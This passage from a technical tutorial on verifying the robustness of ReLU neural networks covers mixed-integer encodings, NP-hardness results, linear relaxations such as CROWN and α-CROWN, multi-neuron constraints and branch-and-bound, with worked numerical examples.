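When **a = 1**, the third constraint becomes y ≤ z. Together with y ≥ z, this gives y = z, and y ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0, so the ReLU is active. The fourth constraint becomes y ≤ u, which already holds because z ≤ u.

When **a = 0**, the fourth constraint becomes y ≤ 0. Together with y ≥ 0, this gives y = 0, and y ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0, so the ReLU is inactive. The third constraint becomes 0 ≤ z − l, which already holds because z ≥ l.

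When z = 0, both values of a are possible and both give y = 0. Stable ReLUs do not need the variable a. For the first ReLU of the example network at ε = 0.5, where l = −1 and u = 1, the constraints are y1 ≥ 0, y1 ≥ x1 + x2, y1 ≤ x1 + x2 + 1 − a1 and y1 ≤ a1. With the second ReLU encoded in the same way, a solver finds that the minimum of 1.2 − y1 − y2 is 0.2.

Any valid l and u give the same exact answer, but tight bounds let the solver reach it much faster. A solver usually begins by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program but allows outputs that the real ReLU cannot produce. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxed constraints allow y to be as large as −lu/(u − l). That is 0.5 for bounds of −1 and 1, and 50 for bounds of −100 and 100. With loose bounds, the relaxed problem therefore gives only a loose bound on the true margin, and the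 solver has to fix many more variables before it reaches a conclusion. Tight bounds also prove more ReLUs stable, which removes their variables.

Bounds that are too tight are worse than loose ones. If u is mistakenly set to 0.5 when z can reach 1, the constraints exclude valid inputs, and the solver may miss a counterexample among them.

Tjeng and colleagues measured how loose bounds affect verification of the digit classifier with 121 unstable ReLUs. When they computed l and u for all valid images rather than for the ε-ball, the average time to solve the main problem rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds. In a separate test, they replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. The average number of subproblems explored rose from about 2 to 1,279, and 3% of the queries timed out.

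### NP-completeness

As mentioned earlier, a complete verifier may need a long time because the question "does a counterexample exist?" is NP-complete. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is at most some fixed power of the size of its input, which here is the verification query. A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate that we can check in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if we can also translate every other question in NP into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete question would therefore give one for every question in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

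Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that the counterexample question is NP-complete for ReLU networks. This is correct, but Sälzer and Lange found gaps in the proof (*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, 2021). To show that the question is in NP, Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the certificate, but they did not show that its coordinates can be written with polynomially many digits. Without that bound, checking the certificate might take more than polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange instead used the activation pattern, which needs one bit per ReLU and can be checked in polynomial time by solving one linear program. It also follows that whenever a counterexample exists, there is one with polynomially many digits.

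The other half of the proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a verification query. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. For example, the formula

(X1 or X2 or X3) and (not X1 or not X2 or X3)

is true when X1 is true and the other two variables are false.

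The translation represents false as 0 and true as 1, but the network's inputs can also take any value in between. Katz and colleagues added a small subnetwork to exclude intermediate values, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it also allows ½. Their replacement uses |x − ½|, which a network can compute as ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x). For x between 0 and 1, |x − ½| reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and 1.

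Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, give a version with one hidden layer, which we can write as a robustness query. Let the reference input be (½, ½, ½) and ε = ½, so that every input ranges from 0 to 1. For the formula above, the scores are:

- score of A = 1.5
- score of B = |x1 − ½| + |x2 − ½| + |x3 − ½| − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − x3 − 1)

The last two terms are penalties, one per clause. If all inputs are 0 or 1, a penalty is 0 when its clause is true and 1 when it is false. At the reference input, B's score is 0 and the network classifies it as A. B's score is at most 1.5, and it reaches 1.5 only if every input is 0 or 1 and both penalties are 0. With ties counted as before, the counterexamples are therefore exactly the true/false assignments that satisfy the formula. For example, (1, 0, 0) is a counterexample because B's score there is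 1.5, but at (1, 1, 0) the second clause is false and B's score is only 0.5.

The same construction works for any number of variables n and clauses m, with A's score set to n/2. It uses 2n + m ReLUs, so we can build the network in polynomial time. A complete verifier that ran in polynomial time on every network would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes that deciding whether the property holds for every input in the ball is coNP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, but a proof of robustness may have to cover exponentially many cases, and no known form of certificate for robustness is always short.

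### Restrictions that do not remove the hardness

The 3-SAT construction shows that verification is hard even with one hidden layer. Sälzer and Lange also proved hardness for networks whose weights and biases take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that verification can be hard even for very narrow networks, so limiting the number of neurons per layer does not by itself make it tractable. *Iterated Narrow Networks* proves that verification is coNP-complete for networks only four neurons wide.

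Verification takes polynomial time if the number of inputs d and the number of hidden layers h are fixed. Froese and colleagues describe an algorithm that lists all the regions and solves one linear program for each, in time n^(hd) multiplied by a polynomial. With two hidden layers and five inputs, the first factor is already n^10. They also show that no algorithm can do much better in general, assuming that 3-SAT needs exponential time. If the number of layers may grow, the problem is NP-hard even with a single input.

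Approximation can be hard too. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of about ln n of the true ℓ1 distance to the nearest counterexample. Here n is the number of neurons, so the factor is about 9.2 for 10,000 neurons. However, Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, placed most of the robustness questions he studied for piecewise linear networks in P or NP when the distance is ℓ1 or ℓ∞.

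### What the worst case means for trained networks

Unless P = NP, every sound and complete verifier has queries on which its running time grows faster than any polynomial. Faster hardware and better engineering can delay this problem but not eliminate it. However, the theorem does not identify the hard queries or show that networks trained on real data produce them.

The networks in the proof are unusual because every ReLU in the 3-SAT query is unstable. The ReLUs that compute |x − ½| have z0 = 0, and those for the clauses have z0 = −½ and S = 3, so |z0| is well below εS = 1.5. By contrast, fewer than 1% of the ReLUs were unstable in the largest digit classifier that Tjeng and colleagues examined. Sälzer and Lange showed that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. A verifier can replace ReLUs with linear functions once it has proved them stable,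 so it is enough for the number of unstable ReLUs to stay below such a limit.

The difficulty of exact verification does not appear to depend on exact coincidences, such as the tie at 1.5 in the example, which the random variation of training would destroy. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) considers networks whose weights and biases lie between −1 and 1, and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005, to each of them. Even then, no sound and complete verifier can have a polynomial expected running time for every original network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems in polynomial time.

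The proof replaces the tie with a gap that grows with the number of clauses, m. It relies on the known result that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be true together from formulas in which at most 90% can. Soltanalian's network has a maximum output of m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second. A threshold halfway between these values is m/60 away from each. The shift caused by the noise also grows with m, but it is less than m/60 with high probability. The chance that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), or about 0.0003 for 64 clauses.

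Hard networks are therefore not isolated cases, but the theorem still starts from a deliberately designed network and adds noise to it. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not predict running times for trained networks. It also does not rule out fast algorithms when few ReLUs are unstable or when training produces large margins.

A large margin can make a query easy even when many ReLUs are unstable, because even a rough lower bound on the margin over the whole ball may be positive. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) therefore describes the difficulty of a query by its minimum margin as well as its fraction of unstable neurons. If we raise A's score in the example network from 1.2 to 2, the margin is at least 2 − 2ε, since B's score is at most 2ε. At ε = 0.5 this bound is 1, which proves robustness without examining any activation pattern,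 although both ReLUs are unstable.

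## Lower bounds on the margin from linear relaxation

A verifier can prove robustness without computing the exact minimum margin if it finds a positive lower bound L on the margin over the whole ε-ball. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fast and Complete* that no conclusion follows if L is zero or negative. A bound of −0.3, for example, is correct whether the true minimum is 0.2 or −0.2.

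The methods below avoid the exponential cost of checking every activation pattern, and they differ in how far L falls below the true minimum.

### Interval arithmetic

The method that needs the least computation calculates a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, layer by layer. The lower limit of a weighted sum uses the lower limits of inputs with positive weights and the upper limits of inputs with negative weights. The upper limit does the reverse. A ReLU maps the interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

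For the example network, this gives:

- x1 and x2 lie between −ε and ε, so z1 and z2 lie between −2ε and 2ε.
- Each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 2ε.
- The margin, 1.2 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2), is at least 1.2 − 4ε.

This proves robustness for every ε below 0.3, but the property holds up to 0.6. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two ReLUs as independent, even though the first outputs 2ε only at (ε, ε) and the second only at (ε, −ε). This error usually grows from layer to layer.

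The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice, so it is practical to repeat throughout training. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) cites work from 2018 that trained networks on their interval bounds and reached the best verified accuracy of the time. Training can therefore produce networks for which even loose bounds are good enough.

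### The triangle relaxation

To keep track of how neurons depend on each other, we can bound a ReLU's output y by linear functions of its pre-activation z instead of by constants. For a stable ReLU, y = z or y = 0 is exact. For an unstable one, with l < 0 < u, we need one line above the graph and one below it.

**Upper line.** Between l and u, the graph runs from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above the straight line between these two points. That line has slope u/(u − l) and is 0 at z = l, which gives

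y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Any line y = αz with α between 0 and 1 stays on or below the ReLU graph. For positive z, αz is at most z, and for negative z, αz is at most 0. Setting α = 0 gives the bound y ≥ 0, and setting α = 1 gives y ≥ z.

Together, y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and the upper line enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Ehlers used this relaxation in Planet. Salman and colleagues show that the triangle is the smallest convex set containing the ReLU's graph between l and u, so no other valid linear inequality in z and y alone can tighten it.

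The mixed-integer encoding from the previous section gives the same triangle if a may take any value between 0 and 1. Multiplying y ≤ z − l(1 − a) by u and y ≤ u·a by −l, then adding the results, cancels the terms in a and leaves the upper line.

The triangle's area is −lu/2, so halving both l and u reduces it to a quarter. Tight bounds therefore matter as much here as for a mixed-integer solver.

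### The backward pass of CROWN

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which turns these lines into a bound on the margin without a linear-programming solver. It starts at the output and works back to the input:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant.
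2. Replace the output y of each unstable ReLU with a line in z. If the coefficient of y is negative, a larger y lowers the margin, so use the upper line. If it is positive, use the lower line αz. Replace stable ReLUs with z or 0.
3. Write each z as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus its bias, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear function a · x + c that is at most the margin everywhere in the ball.
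5. Minimise this function over the ball. The minimum is a · x0 + c − ε(|a1| + … + |ad|).

Step 2 uses the sign of the coefficient accumulated so far, not the sign of a single weight in the network, so the same ReLU may need its upper line for one rival class and its lower line for another.

Step 2 also requires l and u for every ReLU. CROWN computes them layer by layer, treating each pre-activation as the output of a smaller network and running the same procedure on it. For m layers of n neurons each, the total number of operations grows as m²n³. Zhang and colleagues obtained bounds for a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

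In the example network, l = −2ε and u = 2ε for both ReLUs, so the upper line is z/2 + ε. Both outputs have coefficient −1 in the margin, and step 2 selects the upper line for each:

margin ≥ 1.2 − (z1/2 + ε) − (z2/2 + ε) = 1.2 − 2ε − (z1 + z2)/2.

Since z1 + z2 = 2x1, this is 1.2 − 2ε − x1. The input x2 cancels, which could not happen with intervals. The minimum over the ball is 1.2 − 3ε, at x1 = ε.

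| Bound | Formula | Proves the property for | ε = 0.35 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1.2 − 4ε | ε < 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| Linear relaxation | 1.2 − 3ε | ε < 0.4 | 0.15 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| True minimum | 1.2 − 2ε | ε < 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The column for ε = 0.35 also shows how tighter bounds stabilise deeper ReLUs. If the margin fed into another ReLU, as in the previous section, interval bounds would leave that ReLU unstable, while the backward pass would prove it active.

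The linear relaxation gives a negative bound at both ε = 0.5 and ε = 0.7, although the network is robust at 0.5 but not at 0.7. A quick test can sometimes distinguish such cases. In *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) run the real network on the input that minimises the linear bound. In the example, (ε, 0) is such an input. At ε = 0.7 the network's margin there is −0.2, so the input is a counterexample to the property. At ε = 0.5 the margin is 0.2, and the query remains undecided.

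### Choosing the lower line

The slope α did not affect this result because both output weights are negative, so the backward pass never used a lower line. When a coefficient is positive, the choice of α can determine whether the proof succeeds.

CROWN sets α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the line αz and the ReLU's graph, which is αl²/2 to the left of 0 and (1 − α)u²/2 to the right. The total is linear in α, so its minimum is at α = 0 or α = 1. Fast-Lin, the earlier method from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, always gives the lower line the same slope as the upper line, u/(u − l).

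Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, averaging over 100 images. On a four-layer MNIST network, CROWN raised the average verified ℓ∞ radius from 0.0082 to 0.0100 and increased the time per image from 1.5 to 3.6 seconds. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, it raised the average radius by 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169.

The smallest area does not always give the best bound for a particular query, however. Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 2 and the margin

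0.3 + ReLU(x) − x/2.

The term −x/2 could come from a second, stably active ReLU. The true minimum is 0.3, at x = 0. ReLU(x) has a positive coefficient, so the backward pass replaces it with αx, and the bound is the minimum of 0.3 + (α − 0.5)x:

| α | Source of this value | Linear function | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CROWN's rule, since 2 ≥ 1 | 0.3 + x/2 | −0.2 |
| 2/3 | Fast-Lin's slope | 0.3 + x/6 | 0.13 |
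| 0.5 | best value | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0 | other extreme | 0.3 − x/2 | −0.7 |

CROWN's rule fails to prove the property here, although Fast-Lin's slope succeeds.

Xu and colleagues therefore make every α adjustable. Their method, α-CROWN, computes how the lower bound changes with each α, moves each α in the direction that raises the bound, and clips it to the range from 0 to 1. In the one-input example, the bound is 0.8 − α for α between 0.5 and 1. Starting from α = 1, a single step of 0.25 gives α = 0.75 and a positive bound of 0.05, which completes the proof.

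The bound is valid at every step, so the procedure can stop before it reaches the best α, though the bound may then be looser. The calculation also resembles ordinary network training, so it runs well on graphics processors.

### Comparison with the full linear program

CROWN uses only one lower line per ReLU, but a linear program can impose all three sides of every triangle and minimise the margin subject to them. In the one-input example, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x together give the exact minimum of 0.3 without the need to choose α.

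For fixed l and u, the best choice of α gives the same bound as the linear program. Xu and colleagues explain that each α corresponds to a variable in the program's dual, a companion problem with the same optimal value. Optimising α can therefore replace solving the linear program, and they estimate that it is one or two orders of magnitude faster. In the example network, the linear program also gives 1.2 − 3ε. It reaches this value at (ε, 0), where the triangles allow each ReLU to output 1.5ε, although the true output is ε.

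α-CROWN can even produce a tighter bound than a linear program that takes its l and u from a fixed earlier calculation. In deeper layers, l and u themselves depend on α, so adjusting α can shrink the triangles as well. Suppose we feed the example network's margin at ε = 0.5 into a third ReLU and subtract the result from 1.3:

- z3 = 1.2 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2)
- new margin = 1.3 − ReLU(z3)

The backward pass gives z3 a lower bound of −0.3, as before. An upper bound on z3 requires lower bounding lines for the first two ReLUs. If both lines use the same α, then z3 ≤ 1.2 − 2αx1, which is at most 1.2 + α.

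CROWN's rule sets α = 1 because u = |l| = 1, which gives z3 an upper bound of 2.2. The upper line for the third ReLU is then 0.88(z3 + 0.3). Since z3 never exceeds 1.2, the line's highest value is 0.88 × 1.5 = 1.32, and the linear program gives the new margin a lower bound of −0.02. With α = 0, the upper bound on z3 is 1.2, the line is 0.8(z3 + 0.3), and its highest value is 1.2. The lower bound on the new margin rises to 0.1, which is exact and proves the property.

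Interval arithmetic also gives 1.2 as the upper bound on z3. CROWN is therefore not always tighter than interval arithmetic, and a verifier can get better bounds by computing both and keeping the tighter one for each neuron.

Fast bounds matter most when a verifier needs thousands of them. Xu and colleagues used optimised α inside branch-and-bound on a deep CIFAR-10 network and compared this with a tool that used the same splitting rule but got its bounds by solving linear programs. The average time per query fell from 2,855 to 82 seconds, and the share of queries reaching the one-hour limit fell from 54% to 1.6%. Part of the gain came from bounding many subproblems at once on a graphics processor.

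### The limit on relaxing each ReLU separately

In the example network, the bound is too low by ε because the relaxation treats the two ReLUs separately. Nothing else contributes to the error: l and u are exact, the triangle is the smallest convex set for each ReLU, and the linear program finds the exact minimum over these triangles.

Each triangle allows an output of 1.5ε at z = ε because (ε, 1.5ε) is a weighted average of two points on the ReLU's graph, (2ε, 2ε) with weight 3/4 and (−2ε, 0) with weight 1/4. But z1 equals 2ε only at the input (ε, ε) and −2ε only at (−ε, −ε), and z2 is 0 at both. Averaging these inputs therefore gives z2 = 0, while the linear program gives the first ReLU an output of 1.5ε at a point where z2 = ε. A separate triangle for each ReLU cannot exclude this combination.

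Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They consider methods that relax each ReLU on its own, including Fast-Lin and CROWN, and prove that none can give a better bound than a linear program with the triangle for every ReLU and the tightest l and u that such programs can provide. They also prove that methods that work with the dual of the original problem reach the same optimal value, even though the ReLUs in that problem are exact. Optimising α can beat a linear program with poor values of l and u, but not one whose l and u come from further linear programs.

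The team computed this best possible bound to find out how much the barrier matters in practice. Computing the bound requires solving two linear programs for every hidden neuron, one for l and one for u, and then one for each rival class. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table shows results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The last three columns give the percentage of test images that each method failed to prove robust, including images that the network already misclassifies.

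| Training, and ε in the test | Shown not robust | Exact solver, one-hour limit | Best linear program | Fast backward method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On adversarial examples, 0.1 | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On a relaxation's bounds, 0.1 | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the network trained on adversarial examples, the best linear program proved about 10 percentage points more images robust than the fast method. The exact solver added another 27 percentage points, so at least 27% of the images were robust even though no method in the family could prove it. The barrier matters much less in the last row, where training had adapted the network to this kind of bound.

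The team also used binary search to find the largest radius that each method could verify, for ten images per data set. On MNIST, for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, these radii were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distance at which PGD found a counterexample. The true radius lies between the two, so part of the gap may be because PGD missed closer counterexamples.

Salman and colleagues list three sources of looseness. The relaxation treats the pre-activations in a layer as if they could vary independently within their bounds. Loose bounds in early layers loosen those in later layers, and each unstable ReLU adds its own error. Branch-and-bound addresses the third source by splitting unstable ReLUs. The other approach uses constraints that a separate triangle for each ReLU cannot express.

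*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) does this while still treating one ReLU at a time. It relaxes the ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, so its inequalities can involve the sum's individual inputs as well as the total z. In the example network, x1 is at most ε, so ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ x2 + ε and ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ −x2 + ε. Adding the two inequalities cancels x2 and shows that the outputs sum to at most 2ε. The margin is therefore at least 1.2 − 2ε, which is its true minimum.

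### Constraints over several neurons

A multi-neuron relaxation instead uses inequalities that contain the outputs of several ReLUs. For the example network, one such inequality is

y1 + y2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + ε.

Adding the two separate upper lines gives the same inequality with 2ε in place of ε. We can check the tighter inequality for each activation pattern. If both ReLUs are active, it reduces to z1 + z2 ≤ 2ε, which holds because z1 + z2 = 2x1. If only the first is active, it reduces to z1 − z2 ≤ 2ε, which holds because z1 − z2 = 2x2. The case where only the second is active is symmetric. If neither is active, it reduces to z1 + z2 ≥ −2ε, which also holds. Substituting the tighter inequality into the margin gives a lower bound of 1.2 − x1 − ε, whose minimum is 1.2 − 2ε. The relaxation is now exact and proves the property for every ε below 0.6.

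*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) derives an inequality of this form in a two-neuron example. The tool of the same name usually works with overlapping groups of three ReLUs. For each group, it first computes a polyhedron that contains all possible combinations of pre-activations and excludes many that separate intervals would allow. It then divides the polyhedron according to which ReLUs are active, so that the outputs are linear on each part, and computes a convex set that contains all the parts. It adds the inequalities describing this set to the linear program, along with those from other groups.

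Computing the smallest such set took several minutes for a group of four ReLUs, while PRIMA's approximation took less than 50 milliseconds. The approximation may be slightly larger than the smallest set but always contains it, so the bound remains sound. Even with this faster method, Müller and colleagues obtained the best results from many small groups rather than a few large ones.

PRIMA verified 510 of the first 1,000 MNIST images at ε = 0.026 on a normally trained network with five layers of 100 neurons, taking an average of 159 seconds per image. An earlier multi-neuron tool, kPoly, verified 441 at an average of 307 seconds each. DeepPoly, which computes bounds equivalent to CROWN's, verified about 16% of the images. At most 842 images could have been robust, so PRIMA left about a third of the 1,000 undecided.

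PRIMA also tightened l and u on this network with linear and mixed-integer programs, so its improvement over DeepPoly is not due to joint constraints alone. Tighter relaxations can help only a little on networks trained to be provably robust. On one such MNIST network, PRIMA verified 775 images, compared with 771 for the method from *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*.

Ferrari and colleagues moved PRIMA's constraints from the linear program into the backward pass. Their verifier, MN-BaB, multiplies each constraint by a number γ ≥ 0 and adds it to the expression for the margin. In the example, the added term is γ(y1 + y2 − (z1 + z2)/2 − ε). The constraint guarantees that this term is never positive, so adding it cannot raise the expression above the true margin. For γ between 0 and 1, the backward pass then gives

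margin ≥ 1.2 − 3ε + γε.

Setting γ = 0 gives the ordinary bound, and γ = 1 gives the true minimum. MN-BaB optimizes γ and α together by taking gradient steps on a GPU. A similar multiplier, β, enforces the splits made during branch-and-bound.

Ferrari and colleagues measured the effect of the constraints on two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, using 100 images at ε = 1/255 and no splitting:

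| Network | Verified without joint constraints | Time | Verified with joint constraints | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less regularised | 30 | 0.4 s | 39 | 13.2 s |
| More regularised | 58 | 0.7 s | 61 | 4.1 s |

On the less regularised network, nine more proofs took about 33 times as much computing time per image. With splitting, the constraints raised the number of verified images on that network from 42 to 47 and reduced the average time from 247 to 213 seconds, compared with the same splitting rule without them. Each bound took longer to compute, but the search needed two to three orders of magnitude fewer subproblems. Some verifiers also derive joint constraints during the search, in the form of cutting planes.

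Joint constraints take less computation when applied only where they are likely to help. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, select two or three unstable neurons from a single layer and use ordinary single-neuron bounds elsewhere. They choose the neurons with a score adapted from a rule for choosing splits, since both are meant to identify neurons whose relaxation is too loose. The method generates 4 combinations of outputs to bound for two neurons and 20 for three, regardless of network size.

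Shmuel and Katz added this method to Marabou and ran it once per query, before the first split. They compared it with DeepPoly and with a variant that generates joint constraints for nearly all unstable neurons, on 344 MNIST robustness queries with a limit of just under four hours:

| First bounding step | Queries solved | Mean time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 202 | 751 s |
| Joint constraints for 2–3 neurons | 301 | 619 s |
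| Joint constraints for nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 s |

Each method's mean time counts only the queries it solved, so the number solved is the better comparison. The largest gain was on a network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where the partial method solved 98 of 100 queries and DeepPoly solved 33. On easy queries, the extra step usually just added time.

None of the test networks used ReLU alone. Most used LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of setting them to 0. On a network that combined ReLU with two other piecewise-linear functions, the partial method and DeepPoly each solved 18 of 36 queries. The slower variant did best on one network, which combined ReLU with multiplication and softmax layers. It solved all 36 queries, compared with 29 for the partial method and 10 for DeepPoly, but took almost two hours per query on average, while the partial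 method took less than a minute on those it solved.

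## Branch-and-bound over unstable ReLUs

When a linear relaxation gives a lower bound of 0 or less, the verifier can divide the ε-ball into smaller parts and bound the margin on each. Branch-and-bound divides the ball by the sign of one ReLU's pre-activation, so that ReLU is linear on each side of the split and needs no relaxation. The verifier then splits again only the parts where the bound is still 0 or less. Bunel and colleagues trace the scheme to a 1960 paper by Land and Doig.

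### The algorithm

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole ε-ball. This is the root of the search tree.
2. If the bound is positive, stop and report the property as verified.
3. Otherwise, look for a counterexample, for instance by running the network on the input that minimises the bound. If the network's margin there is 0 or less, stop and report the property as refuted.
4. Choose an open subproblem, which at first is the root, and an unstable ReLU in it. Create two children, one with the added condition z ≥ 0 and the other with z ≤ 0.
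5. Compute a lower bound for each child. The ReLU just split becomes z in the first child and 0 in the second.
6. Discard a child if its bound is positive or if no input satisfies all its conditions. Search the others for a counterexample as in step 3, and add them to the open subproblems.
7. If no open subproblems remain, report the property as verified. Otherwise, return to step 4.

If the time limit passes first, the query is undecided. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* mentions capping the number of splits or subproblems as another way to limit the work.

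A subproblem takes little memory because the network and the ε-ball are the same for every subproblem. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes each subproblem by its list of sign conditions and keeps the open subproblems in a queue.

Bunel and colleagues point out that a working verifier needs a rule for choosing the next subproblem, a rule for splitting it and a method for computing bounds. Reluplex and Planet differ mainly in the last two. Planet uses the upper line of the triangle relaxation, while Reluplex uses only the looser constant limit y ≤ u. However, Planet has no rule for preferring one ReLU over another when splitting.

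### The search tree for the example network

For the example network at ε = 0.5, both pre-activations range from −1 to 1. The margin is 1.2 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2), so the verifier replaces each unstable ReLU with its upper line, z/2 + 0.5. The search produces five nodes:

| Node | Conditions | Linear lower bound | Minimum | Reached at | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.2 − x1 | −0.3 | (0.5, 0) | split z1 |
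| 2 | z1 ≤ 0 | 0.7 − 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 | 0.2 | (0.5, −0.5) | discard |
| 3 | z1 ≥ 0 | 0.7 − 1.5x1 − 0.5x2 | −0.3 | (0.5, 0.5) | split z2 |
| 4 | z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | 1.2 − x1 − x2 | 0.2 | (0.5, 0.5) | discard |
| 5 | z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 1.2 − 2x1 | 0.2 | (0.5, 0) | discard |

The network's actual margin is 0.2 at the minimisers of nodes 1 and 3, so neither minimiser is a counterexample. No subproblems remain open after node 5, so the property holds at ε = 0.5.

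The first split improves the bound on only one side. At (0.5, 0.5), z1 equals its upper limit of 1, where the upper line already meets the ReLU's graph, so making the first ReLU exact changes nothing there. The whole error of 0.5 comes from the second ReLU, whose true output at that point is 0 while its upper line gives 0.5.

On the inactive side the verifier never has to split z2, so it covers two activation patterns with a single bound. The saving is small here but grows quickly with the number of unstable ReLUs. If a query has 121 of them and the verifier discards a subproblem after 20 splits, it rules out up to 2^101 patterns at once.

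The root bound is 1.2 − 3ε, and each of the three discarded nodes has a bound of 1.2 − 2ε. The root bound alone proves the property for ε < 0.4, and the same tree proves it for 0.4 ≤ ε < 0.6.

At ε = 0.75 the verifier refutes the property at the root, without splitting. The lower bound is −1.05, and one of its minimisers, (0.75, 0), is a counterexample because the network's margin there is −0.3.

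A split can also stabilise other ReLUs. In the version of the network with 0.8 subtracted from both pre-activations, z1 ≥ 0 means that x1 + x2 ≥ 0.8. At ε = 0.5, neither input exceeds 0.5, so both must be at least 0.3. Then z2 = x1 − x2 − 0.8 is at most −0.6, and the second ReLU is inactive throughout this child. *Learning to Split* (2025) notes that a verifier need not branch on a ReLU whose state is already known. Shmuel and Katz describe recomputing the bounds after each split as a way to slow the growth of the tree. Recomputing every l and u takes time, however, and Bunel and colleagues found that updating only some layers is sometimes enough.

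### Soundness and termination

The children cover the parent because every input in the parent subproblem gives the chosen pre-activation a value z that is at least 0 or at most 0. The root is the whole ε-ball, so by induction the discarded and open subproblems together always cover the ball. When no open subproblems remain, every input lies in a discarded one. That subproblem is not empty, so the verifier must have discarded it because its lower bound was positive. The margin is therefore positive at every input if the bounding method is sound.

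Inputs with z = 0 belong to both children. Bunel and colleagues define a split as a division into non-overlapping parts, which would require z < 0 on one side, but linear programs need constraints that include the boundary. The overlap is harmless because covering an input twice cannot hide a counterexample.

A report of a counterexample is also correct, because the verifier has run the network on that input.

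**The search ends.** Suppose k ReLUs are unstable at the root and each child keeps its parent's bounds wherever its own are looser. Then no new ReLU becomes unstable further down. Each split fixes one of the k, so a path from the root contains at most k splits. The tree has at most 2^(k+1) − 1 nodes, which is seven for the example network and about 2.1 million for k = 20.

When a leaf has no unstable ReLUs left, the verifier cannot split it further, so it must solve the exact linear program for the leaf's activation pattern. An inconclusive bound would leave the query unresolved. If the program's minimum is positive or no input satisfies its constraints, the verifier discards the leaf. Otherwise, the program's solution is a counterexample.

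With this last step, branch-and-bound decides every query in finite time. This argument applies to exact arithmetic, whereas real verifiers use rounded numbers.

### How β-CROWN uses the split conditions

A verifier that computes its bounds by linear programming can add each split condition to the program. CROWN's backward pass cannot include these conditions. It replaces the split ReLU with z or 0, but then minimises the resulting linear function over the entire box, including inputs that violate the split condition. This made no difference in the worked example because each minimiser happened to satisfy its node's conditions. In general it does matter, and Xu and colleagues proved that branch-and-bound with these bounds alone is not complete.

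A network with a single input x between −1 and 1 shows the problem. Let the margin be

0.1 + ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

The first ReLU's output is never smaller than the second's, so the margin is at least 0.1 and the property holds. With the best choice of α, the root bound is −0.025, so the verifier has to split. After it has split both ReLUs, the four leaves are:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Margin | Inputs in the leaf | Minimum over the box | Minimum over the leaf |
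|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 1.1 | 0.5 to 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| active | inactive | 0.6 + x | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| inactive | active | 0.6 − x | none | −0.4 | none |
| inactive | inactive | 0.1 | −1 to −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

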